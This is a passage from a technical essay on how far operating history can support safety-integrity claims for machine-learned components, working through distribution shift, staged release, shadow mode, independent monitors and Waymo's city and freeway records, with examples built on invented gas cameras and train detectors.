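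Schäbe and Braband credit the unit with 116 error-free missions of about an hour each. They count flights up to 2003, so some came after the accident. By the zero-failure formula, 116 error-free flights support a failure probability of no more than about one in 40. Failure was certain on the new flight path, and simulations of that path reproduced it. More flights on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, because none of them could have reached the limit.

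A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and in 1992 they dropped the real unit from the full flight simulations. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that "previous use on Ariane 4" had validated the unit.

### Counting each condition separately

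We can calculate the effect of new surroundings by sorting a component's inputs into conditions, such as clear air and fog. Let fᵢ be the share of inputs that arrive in condition i, and pᵢ the probability of failure on each of those inputs. The overall failure probability is

p = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

The shares fᵢ make up the operational profile, and the failure probabilities pᵢ depend on the component. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a component receives now and those in its training data or operating history.

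Suppose a detector fails once per million inputs in clear air and once per 10,000 in fog. Its maker moves it from a site with 1% fog to one with 20%.

| Condition | Failures per million inputs in that condition | Old site: share | Old site: contribution | New site: share | New site: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Fog | 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 20% | 20.0 |
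| Total | | | 1.99 | | 20.8 |

The detector fails about ten times as often at the new site as at the old one, although its software has not changed. Half of its failures happened in fog at the old site, compared with 96% at the new one.

An assessor rarely knows the failure probability in each condition. The record usually supports only a limit on the total, but this still gives a limit for the new site if the assessor knows how the shares have changed. Write gᵢ for the new shares, and let R be the largest of the ratios gᵢ/fᵢ. Each condition's contribution grows by a factor of at most R, so

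new p ≤ R × old p

In the example, R is 20 because fog has become 20 times as common, so the bound is about 40 failures per million inputs, roughly twice the true figure. The bound is higher because it must hold even if every failure at the old site happened in fog.

The bound is hard to use when the record is short. Suppose that 1% of the leaks in the gas cameras' record happened in fog, and the maker wants a SIL 2 claim for a plant where 20% of leaks will. To support a rate of one miss in 100 leaks there, the old record must support a rate of one in 2,000, which takes about 5,990 leaks without a miss. The fleet of 2,000 cameras would need 30 years to encounter that many leaks.

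A maker who has recorded the weather needs far less new evidence, because the 5,990 leaks are needed only to include about 60 in fog. If the network has already detected 300 leaks without a miss, three of them in fog, then 57 controlled releases in fog without a miss would support the same claim at 95% confidence. This holds only if the releases resemble the leaks and fog at the new plant, and the two weather categories capture the differences that affect the network's performance.

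Each condition's share must also be its share of leaks, not of hours. If joints tend to leak on cold mornings, and cold mornings tend to be foggy, then fog could be present for 5% of the year but 20% of the leaks.

For a condition that the component has never operated in, the old share is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the formula gives no limit. If 5% of leaks at the new plant will happen in snow, and none did at the old sites, the camera might miss all of them. Its miss rate would then be at least 5%, five times the SIL 2 limit, whatever its record elsewhere. Ariane 5 was an extreme case because its whole flight path was new.

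### Why a network is more exposed than a transmitter

Ariane's engineers could have found the dangerous condition by reading the code and comparing its numerical limit with the planned trajectory. The Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operational restrictions, which would have prompted that comparison.

The maker of a neural network can't write such a declaration from the weights, because no weight corresponds to the thickest fog or the lowest sun that the network can handle. The maker has to guess which conditions matter and then test them, and it's easy to leave one out. For example, the National Academies' classifier took snow for evidence of a bear, but an engineer listing the conditions for that task would probably think of distance, lighting and breeds of dog before thinking of the ground.

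A network that detects leaks in fog and against low sun might still miss them when fog scatters the low sun. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, so a record of 300 leaks covers fewer than a third of them. Salako and Muhammad deal with this by restricting each calculation to an "operational slice", such as dry urban daytime driving at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on one software version. They treat a neighbouring speed band as a different slice. Narrower slices make the claim more credible but contain fewer observations.

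Because training favours common situations, a network's failure probability is likely to be highest in the rarest conditions. The move in the fog example raised the overall failure rate so much because it made one of these difficult conditions more common, whereas an increase in an easy condition would have had very little effect.

Ariane's unit shut down, but it did at least detect an error. The gas camera gives no sign when a picture is unlike any it has processed before.

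Driverless taxis provide some recent measurements of how much performance varies between places. Waymo publishes its crash rates by city, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

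| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4% more (small sample) |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 35% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not covered |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 71% fewer |

Waymo's cars had injury crashes about 1.5 times as often in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. There were roughly 58 such crashes in one city and 52 in the other, so the difference is probably not due to chance. It is small compared with the tenfold change in the fog example. But Waymo evaluates each new configuration before release, so the figures don't show what would happen if it deployed its cars in an unfamiliar city without that evaluation. They also include crashes that other drivers caused, and they combine many versions of the software.

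Human crash rates are a poor guide to where the software will perform worse. People have injury crashes far more often in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but Waymo's cars have them less often in San Francisco.

Whether a system's record looks better or worse in a new place can depend on what the assessor counts. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate relative to local drivers was 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo, which measured injury crashes, found that its cars had their largest advantage in San Francisco. The two comparisons cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both may be right. A safety case for a particular dangerous failure needs figures for that failure, and an overall crash rate is a weak substitute.

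### A new site and a slow change at the old one

A company that moves a camera to another plant knows when the camera's operating conditions will change. It can therefore compare the two sites, test the conditions that are more common at the new one, and delay connecting the camera to the shutdown system. IEC 61511 already requires a company claiming prior use to show that the operating environments are similar.

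Operating conditions can drift gradually, with no single date that marks the change. A plant may add a steam vent, repaint its pipes, change its floodlights or let bushes grow in front of a fence. None of these changes would normally lead anyone to reopen the camera's safety case. On a railway, new platforms and different work clothing could change conditions in the same way.

The old record then averages over conditions that no longer exist. If fog at one site rose steadily from 1% to 20% over ten years, the detector in the earlier example would average about 11 failures per million inputs over the decade, but its current rate would be nearly 21. The assessor could use only the final year, but for the camera fleet that would leave about 200 leaks in the record instead of 2,000.

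Seasonal changes are easier to handle because they recur. A record covering whole years contains winter in roughly the right proportion, while one from April to September contains no winter. Schäbe and Braband ask for a record from an environment typical of the intended use, including the changes that normally occur in it.

The shares in the formula are much easier to monitor than missed leaks, because a plant can log visibility, rain and the sun's position without knowing whether the network was right. Each year, engineers can compare these logs with the conditions in the operating record and recalculate R, though only for the conditions that were logged. If fog's share of leaks has doubled and no other condition's share has more than doubled, R is 2, so a record that supported one miss in 200 now supports only one in 100. This yearly check would meet part of the need for drift detection,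 which safe.trAIn did not apply to its train.

A familiar site can also produce a condition so rare that it is effectively new. On 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The event led to the flood recall described earlier. The road had not changed, but millions of dry miles in the same city would not have shown how the car would respond to the flood.

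### Using winter evidence in summer

When an assessor has good reason to think that new conditions are easier than the old ones, discarding the old record seems wasteful, but counting all of it treats that belief as certain. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) proposes a way to give the old record partial credit. It adapts the conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) used for retrained software to a case where the software stays the same and the season changes.

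Their example is a self-driving car that has spent a winter in one city and will now drive there in summer. They divide its driving into scenarios, each a short sequence of events on the road, and the assessor starts with three beliefs:

- with 80% confidence, the car fails in no more than one winter scenario in 10,000;
- with 80% confidence, the same limit holds in summer;
- with 90% confidence, the car is no more likely to fail in a summer scenario than in a winter one.

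The assessor wants to claim that the system fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 failure-free summer scenarios give a worst-case confidence in this claim of 84.4% with no winter evidence, and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. They report that the benefit of more winter driving shrinks and then levels off.

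The confidence figures look too high for the stated beliefs, however. Imagine 1,000 cars:

- 700 fail in one scenario in 10,000 in both seasons;
- 100 fail in slightly more than one in 1,000 in both seasons;
- 100 never fail in winter and fail in slightly more than one in 1,000 in summer;
- 100 always fail in winter and fail in one in 10,000 in summer.

This mixture is artificial, but it satisfies all three beliefs, and CBI's guaranteed minimum must hold for every mixture that does. After 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones, about 621, 30, 82 and none of these cars, respectively, would still have a clean record. Confidence in the claim is then 621 out of 733, or 84.7%, so 89.9% can't be the guaranteed minimum. The same beliefs with no winter evidence give 82.7%.

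The published exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios holds up better. On the recalculated figures, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, compared with the published 120. But confidence peaks at about 86% after some 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls instead of levelling off, for the same reason that a very long record of an old software version can count against its replacement.

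Either way, a thousand winter scenarios would reduce the number of clean summer scenarios needed by less than a tenth. With the same starting beliefs and no winter evidence, the assessor would need about 1,730 clean summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence.

The 90% belief also needs support. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on exposure to adverse scenarios, such as rain, poor visibility or heavy traffic in difficult light, which make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. This is a sensible starting point, but by the formula for conditions, if almost all failures occur in adverse scenarios, summer is safer only if its adverse scenarios are less than about 1.6 times as likely to cause a failure as winter's. A network that handles rain well but often fails in glare could violate that condition. The assessor can't calculate the 90% belief from the exposure figures, so they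 still have to judge how well "adverse" describes what is hard for the network.

The method also works only when the new conditions are believed to be easier than the old ones. An assessor who believes that summer is easier than winter can apply winter evidence to summer, but has no similar argument for the reverse. The method therefore doesn't help the maker who moves a camera from 1% fog to 20%. It also doesn't yet cover a change of software and surroundings together, which is left for later work.

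### Waymo on city streets and on freeways

Waymo changes the place and the conditions at once, and its record is long enough to show what a large total can and can't support. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than the human benchmark over the same distance (about 183 versus 1,024), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 versus 58). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes in a smaller sample.

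These differences are too large to be luck. Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers did, averaged over the places where Waymo operated and the software it ran there. That is useful evidence for a passenger on an ordinary street in Phoenix.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is weaker evidence about anything outside that average. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is limited. The cities get little or no snow. The comparison groups many software releases together, and there are too few miles to assess deaths separately. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a warning from Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab that the cars and their software keep changing, so today's version may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo doesn't present the comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough, and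 uses a separate safety case to decide that before each release.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers. The following spring, its cars started entering construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs about ramp closures in one case on 11 April and five on 19 April, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May.

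Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May and decided on a recall on 8 June. According to NHTSA (2026), 3,871 driving systems might be affected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a higher potential for collisions when a car drives at speed through such a zone. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective action after May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.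 The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

A surface-street record of any length is weak evidence about this hazard, because it includes almost no closed freeway lanes. The problem could be hard to see even in a record that included freeways. If construction zones made up 0.1% of a fleet's miles, and its crash rate there were 100 times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only about 10%. A crash rate 82% below that of human drivers would become one 80% below.

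The 13 cases in April and May fell on only three days, so an assessor shouldn't count them as 13 independent failures. Dividing them by the miles driven would give an average rate that doesn't apply to any particular day.

The suspension doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. None of the cases the company described led to a crash, and its safety comparison doesn't include a freeway crash rate. It is also unclear how much of the fault lies in learned components. According to the recall report, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first sounds like a perception error and the second like a planning error, but the report doesn't specify which parts of the software were trained.

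Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, but to return to California's freeways it has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The regulator did not treat the company's record as applying equally everywhere.

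## What can operating history support when it cannot carry the whole claim?

An operating record that is too short or too narrow to justify a SIL can still support smaller claims. It can help show how often a separate safety device will have to act, how well a detector works before anyone relies on it, how quickly a trial can expand, and whether the assumptions in a safety case still hold.

### A simple monitor around the learned component

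Engineers can give a learned component the difficult work and add a conventional monitor that intervenes when something goes wrong. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that developers then build the monitor to the SIL that the learned component would have needed and treat the learned component as non-safety equipment.

This works best where danger is easy to measure. For example, a neural network might control the heating of a chemical reactor to save energy, while a switch cuts off the heating at a fixed temperature, whatever the cause of the overheating. Operating history then only has to show that the network drives the reactor to that temperature less than once a year on average, which takes three reactor-years without such an event at 95% confidence. If the switch fails on at most one demand in 100, the SIL 2 limit, the reactor will overheat dangerously no more than once in 100 years on average.

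*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries. They recommend keeping reliability claims low for complex systems, such as control systems, and getting the necessary risk reduction from simple protection systems.

The monitor must be independent of the component it guards. Morikawa and Matsubara recommend that developers look for failures with a shared cause and failures that spread from one part to the other, and then remove the causes. The reactor's switch needs its own thermometer, because a shared one that read low would give both the network and the switch a wrong temperature. The switch also needs its own means of cutting the power, and the network's computer must have no way to change the limit.

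Separate equipment can still fail in the same circumstances. Suppose a plant backs up the gas camera with conventional point detectors, which respond only to gas that reaches them. The camera misses 50 leaks in 1,000 and the detectors miss 100. If the misses were independent, they would both miss the same 5 or so leaks in 1,000, which is within the SIL 2 limit. But strong wind thins the gas, which makes it harder to see and less likely to set off a detector. If 100 of the leaks happen in strong wind, and those account for 30 of the camera's misses and 60 of the detectors', about 19 leaks in 1,000 will escape both, nearly twice the limit.

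Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, add that nobody can estimate how effective a monitor is without considering the particular vehicle it guards. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of every 100 dangerous errors that a detector makes, and retraining the detector removes 60 of those errors, all of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor now catches 30 of the remaining 40, or 75%. The system is as safe as before because the same 10 errors get through, but an assessor who still assumed 90% would expect only 4.

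The reactor's switch avoids this problem because it measures the danger directly. The camera has no equivalent, because a "no gas" result can only be checked by looking for gas another way. The point detectors can support a SIL claim, but only for gas that reaches them, and the main reason to use the camera is that it can detect leaks that drift past them.

Obstacle detection is harder still. Bishop and colleagues describe braking for a fixed obstacle detected by lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as simple in principle, and they think such monitors could be good enough for vehicles in restricted places such as mines. A train moving through a depot at 15 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² stops in about 11 metres, so a monitor could stop it for anything solid on the track ahead. At 100 km/h the same train needs about 480 metres. On a curve, the monitor would have to distinguish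 a person on the track from a signal post beside it at that distance, which is the job the railway wanted the neural network to do.

A monitor can restrict the conditions in which a component operates instead of checking its answer. Bloomfield and colleagues include an "environmental guard" in their monitor design, alongside guards for the system's health and behaviour. On the train, such a guard could use an ordinary visibility meter to enforce a lower speed in fog. But it works only for conditions that somebody has thought to measure. Engineers could train a second network to recognise unfamiliar scenes, but the National Academies explain that such detectors also make mistakes. A network learns to represent only the features it needed in training, so it may classify an object that is new in some other respect as familiar.

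### Running in shadow

Shadow mode, one of safe.trAIn's sources of field evidence, lets a component take real inputs and make decisions without acting on them. Both the train's detector and the gas camera could run in shadow mode.

Shadow mode makes false alarms easier to identify because no intervention changes what happens next. When the detector signals for braking, the train carries on, so later pictures can show whether the line was clear. A gas leak also continues after a silent alarm, which gives a technician time to find it.

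Operating history can also support a comparison between two versions of a network on the same scenes. If the old and new detectors both run in shadow on all 500 trains, they process the same 5,000 obstacles in a year. If the new version misses none of the obstacles the old one caught, that would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that such regressions occur on fewer than 0.06% of obstacles. This is much better evidence that an update did no harm than the maker's description of the changes.

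But the people still in charge affect what the component encounters. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), an excerpt from a paper by Philip Koopman, Aaron Kane and Jen Black, describes gaps in data from human-driven vehicles that arise because drivers know to avoid certain situations. Train drivers can't steer, but they sound the horn at people near the line and slow down where they expect trouble. Without the horn, some of those people would have been on the track. Once the driver is gone, the detector will face encounters that its shadow record doesn't contain.

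A driver who brakes first can also make the detector's task easier, because the train then approaches the obstacle more slowly and the detector gets more time and clearer pictures. The assessor should therefore count only what the detector reported before the driver reacted.

This effect is weaker for the camera, because operators don't change what a leak looks like. But if the plant cuts back inspection rounds because it has cameras, small leaks that workers used to find early may grow or continue into the night.

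Shadow mode also doesn't test anything that happens after the decision. The nuclear regulators don't accept operating experience as evidence for software functions that the earlier applications never exercised. A year of correct silent alarms therefore provides no evidence that the link to the shutdown valve works, and the plant has to test that separately. Shadow mode doesn't remove the need to find missed leaks and obstacles by other means, either.

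### Releasing in stages

When the component has to start acting, its owner can begin with a few units and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast the owner can add units. They use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate the worst-case probability that the system will get through a stated further amount of operation without a mishap. They don't try to show that the failure rate is below a SIL limit.

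In the simplest version, the assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. Suppose this is 92%, and the owner will approve a stage only if the chance of completing it without a mishap is at least 95%. Any amount of mishap-free operation then justifies a next stage five times as long.

Suppose 920 of 1,000 designs have no dangerous faults. In the worst case, the faults in the other 80 are just frequent enough that 25 of those designs have a mishap in the first period. Over the next five periods of the same length, about 47 of the remaining 55 faulty designs will have a mishap. That is slightly less than 5% of the 975 designs that had no mishap in the first period. This is the worst case because more frequent faults would mostly have caused mishaps in the first period, and rarer ones would be less likely to cause any in the next five.

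The size of the next stage depends heavily on the initial belief. The figures below, from Bishop and colleagues, are for a 95% chance of no mishap. The last column applies when new units enter service at a constant rate.

| Initial probability of no dangerous faults | Further operation justified, as a multiple of past operation | Further calendar time, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
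| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

The middle rows are more useful than the last, where an assessor who starts at 95% already has nearly all the confidence the stage requires. If the initial belief is 92% and a mine runs a fixed number of driverless trucks, two months without a mishap could justify the remaining ten months of a one-year trial. Five years without a mishap could justify the remaining 25 years of the trucks' working lives.

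A mishap-free record covers less future time when the fleet is growing, because operation accumulates faster. If the owner adds trucks at a constant rate, total operation increases with the square of the time. Five times as much further operation brings the total to six times the original, which the fleet reaches after √6, or about 2.45, times the original period. One mishap-free year therefore covers only about the next 17 months. In another of the paper's examples, a fleet has grown steadily for five years and its record covers the next 7.2 years. If production then quadruples, that period drops to 4.5 years and takes about three more years to recover.

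The method requires that neither the system nor its use change between stages, unless the owner can show that the change made it no worse. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained so far, because a fault-free system could not have caused it.

Nobody can assume that a learned system is free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from a belief that its failure probability is very low, and treating that probability as zero while the fleet is small. In their example, an assessor is 80% sure that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and requires a 90% chance of no mishap. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. After those 13 car-months, the nine cars can continue for about four more months.

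This approximation stops holding as the fleet grows, as the gas cameras show. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the network misses no more than one leak in 1,000, and the owner requires a 90% chance of no missed leak in each one-year stage. The owner starts with 100 cameras, which encounter about ten leaks. If the cameras catch all of them, the worst-case calculation allows 450 cameras in the second year, 730 in the third and 850 in the fourth. It never allows more than about 1,050, because that many cameras would encounter 105 leaks in a year, and even a network known to miss exactly one leak in 1,000 would have a 10% chance of missing at least one of them. With all 2,000 cameras, that chance is 18%.

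If the operator starts with 90% confidence that the SIL 3 limit is met, the same calculation for the trains allows 17 in the first year, then 75, 121 and 141 in the next three years, with a ceiling of about 175. But the operator would struggle to justify that initial 90%.

This form of staged release suits the early life of a learned component, when its owner can reasonably expect no failures. For a larger fleet, the owner has to decide how many failures are tolerable and estimate their rate, which Bishop and colleagues' method does not yet cover.

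### Who carries the risk while the evidence comes in?

Koopman objects to the whole approach in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), arguing that bootstrapping from mishap-free driving exposes road users to undue risk, even when the argument starts from a belief that the system is probably perfect. He sees the same problem in releasing software updates to part of a fleet first. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), state that 'Driver-out "safety testing" is unsafe' and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

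The objection is strongest at the first stage, when there is no operating record and the decision rests entirely on the initial belief. If that belief is wrong, the people near the vehicle learn this through an accident. They didn't choose to take part, and someone living beside the line may not accept a 5% chance of a mishap that an owner finds acceptable.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue that fixing faults between stages, which they call "fly-fix-fly", would take an infeasible amount of operation to reach the dependability that life-critical systems need.

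No assessment before release can remove the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong. Strigini (2023) presents staged release as a way to contain the risk from the fleet as a whole. Staged release still exposes people to an uncertain system, but a company that releases its whole fleet at once exposes them to many more copies of it.

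Staging limits the damage a bad network can do, but it doesn't guarantee early detection. Suppose the cameras' network actually misses one leak in 20. Released to all 2,000 sites at once, it would miss about ten leaks in the first year. In a first stage of 100 cameras, it would miss half a leak on average, but it would have a 60% chance of passing. A second stage of 450 cameras would have a 90% chance of exposing the problem, but the network would miss about two more leaks during that stage.

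Koopman proposes bootstrapping from the safety case instead of from vehicle testing. That seems the better basis for driverless trains, because a short record without accidents provides very little evidence about rare encounters with people. The objection to bootstrapping from operation is much weaker for gas cameras if the plant keeps its existing detectors and inspection rounds during the early stages, because a missed leak then leaves workers no worse off than before the camera was installed. A railway can get similar protection by keeping drivers on board, provided they stay attentive.

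Public reaction may set a stricter limit than the mathematics. Koopman (2025) suggests that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If he is right, a train that hits a clearly visible person could end a trial even if its overall record was better than human drivers'.

### One strand of a safety case

A safety case can also use operating history alongside tests, analysis and design evidence, so that no single source has to prove everything. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome give an early example from conventional software. The program DUST-EXPERT advises on safety measures for explosive dusts, and its developers had to show that it met SIL 2. They built it with commercial products such as Windows and a Prolog programming system, for which the main evidence was a large number of users and the suppliers' track records. In the finished safety case, field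 data supported only one of six safety claims, that the program worked correctly, and only for its run-time system. Directed tests, statistical tests and analysis of the specification and source code supported the same claim.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, builds this kind of argument into its requirements. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) reports that the third edition added driverless trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a manufacturer has to answer thousands of questions, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor, and state the test, simulation or field evidence behind each answer. The standard's scope, as published by GlobalSpec, includes collecting field data during the product's life and allows different kinds of argument in the same case.

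But UL says that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The camera's maker therefore has to propose a number of leaks to aim for, explain why it is enough, and persuade an assessor.

UL 4600 also uses field data to check a safety case after release, through safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim in the case still holds. Koopman, in a post he credits largely to Aaron Kane, distinguishes them from ordinary performance figures, which may help measure progress but don't test a safety claim. Total hours in service would be an ordinary figure for the camera. If the safety case claimed a maximum miss rate in fog, the number of leaks that workers found in fog but the camera missed would be a safety performance indicator.

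Operating history is particularly good for disproving strong claims, because that takes far less evidence than supporting them. Showing that a network misses no more than one leak in 1,000 takes about 3,000 leaks without a miss. A network that good would have only a 2% chance of missing any of its first 20 leaks, so one miss among them would give the maker good reason to doubt the claim, years before a clean record could have confirmed it.

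Controlled releases can add to the field record only if they resemble the leaks the camera will encounter in use and are new to the developers. Koopman and colleagues point out that a system repaired until it passes a set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can detect. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes combining tests, field data and near misses into a separate confidence figure for each situation. This would at least prevent a thousand easily detected leaks in clear weather from hiding a lack of evidence about fog.

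The nuclear regulators are stricter than UL 4600. They consider operating experience insufficient by itself for a safety system, or even for less critical safety-related equipment. Under their common position, it can receive the same kind of credit as integrated tests at the factory or on site, but it does not count as evidence that the design is good or that the software functions properly. The functions and inputs must be demonstrably the same as in the recorded use, and the licensee must provide evidence that the data collection left out no significant faults.

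Unlike IEC 61511, the common position generally gives no credit for experience outside safety applications, unless very stringent conditions apply.

The regulators say these positions still apply to machine learning. They also require code that engineers can trace to the software requirements. Nobody can do this for the camera's weights, and no operating record can solve that problem.

### What the camera and the train could claim

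The table gives a judgement of the highest claim that each use could plausibly support for the two invented products.

| Use of the history | Gas camera | What it would still lack | Train's obstacle detector | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a monitor | The conventional detector's own SIL, and none for the camera | Cover for gas that never reaches the conventional detector | Perhaps SIL 2 at depot speed, resting on the monitor | A simple check that works at line speed |
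| Shadow mode | SIL 2 for detection alone | A reliable way to find missed leaks, and tests of the shutdown link | SIL 1 for detection alone | Encounters as they will be without a driver |
| Staged release | One more year with up to 1,050 cameras, at 90% confidence of no missed leak | Grounds for the initial belief, and a claim for the whole fleet | One more year with up to 175 trains, at 90% confidence of no dangerous failure | Grounds for believing that the detector meets SIL 3 |
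| Part of a safety case | SIL 2 for one frozen version in listed conditions | An accepted way to assess the network's development | SIL 1 for one frozen version on one route | The same, and enough encounters with people in poor conditions |

SIL 1 is a harder target for the train than SIL 2 is for the camera. SIL 2 allows the camera to miss one leak in 100. Each train meets an obstacle about once in 600 hours, so SIL 1 allows the detector to miss only about one obstacle in 170, and SIL 2 about one in 1,700. A year of shadow running by the whole fleet would include enough obstacles to test the SIL 2 figure, but the network would have to catch all 5,000, and the railway would need a way to know that none had been missed.
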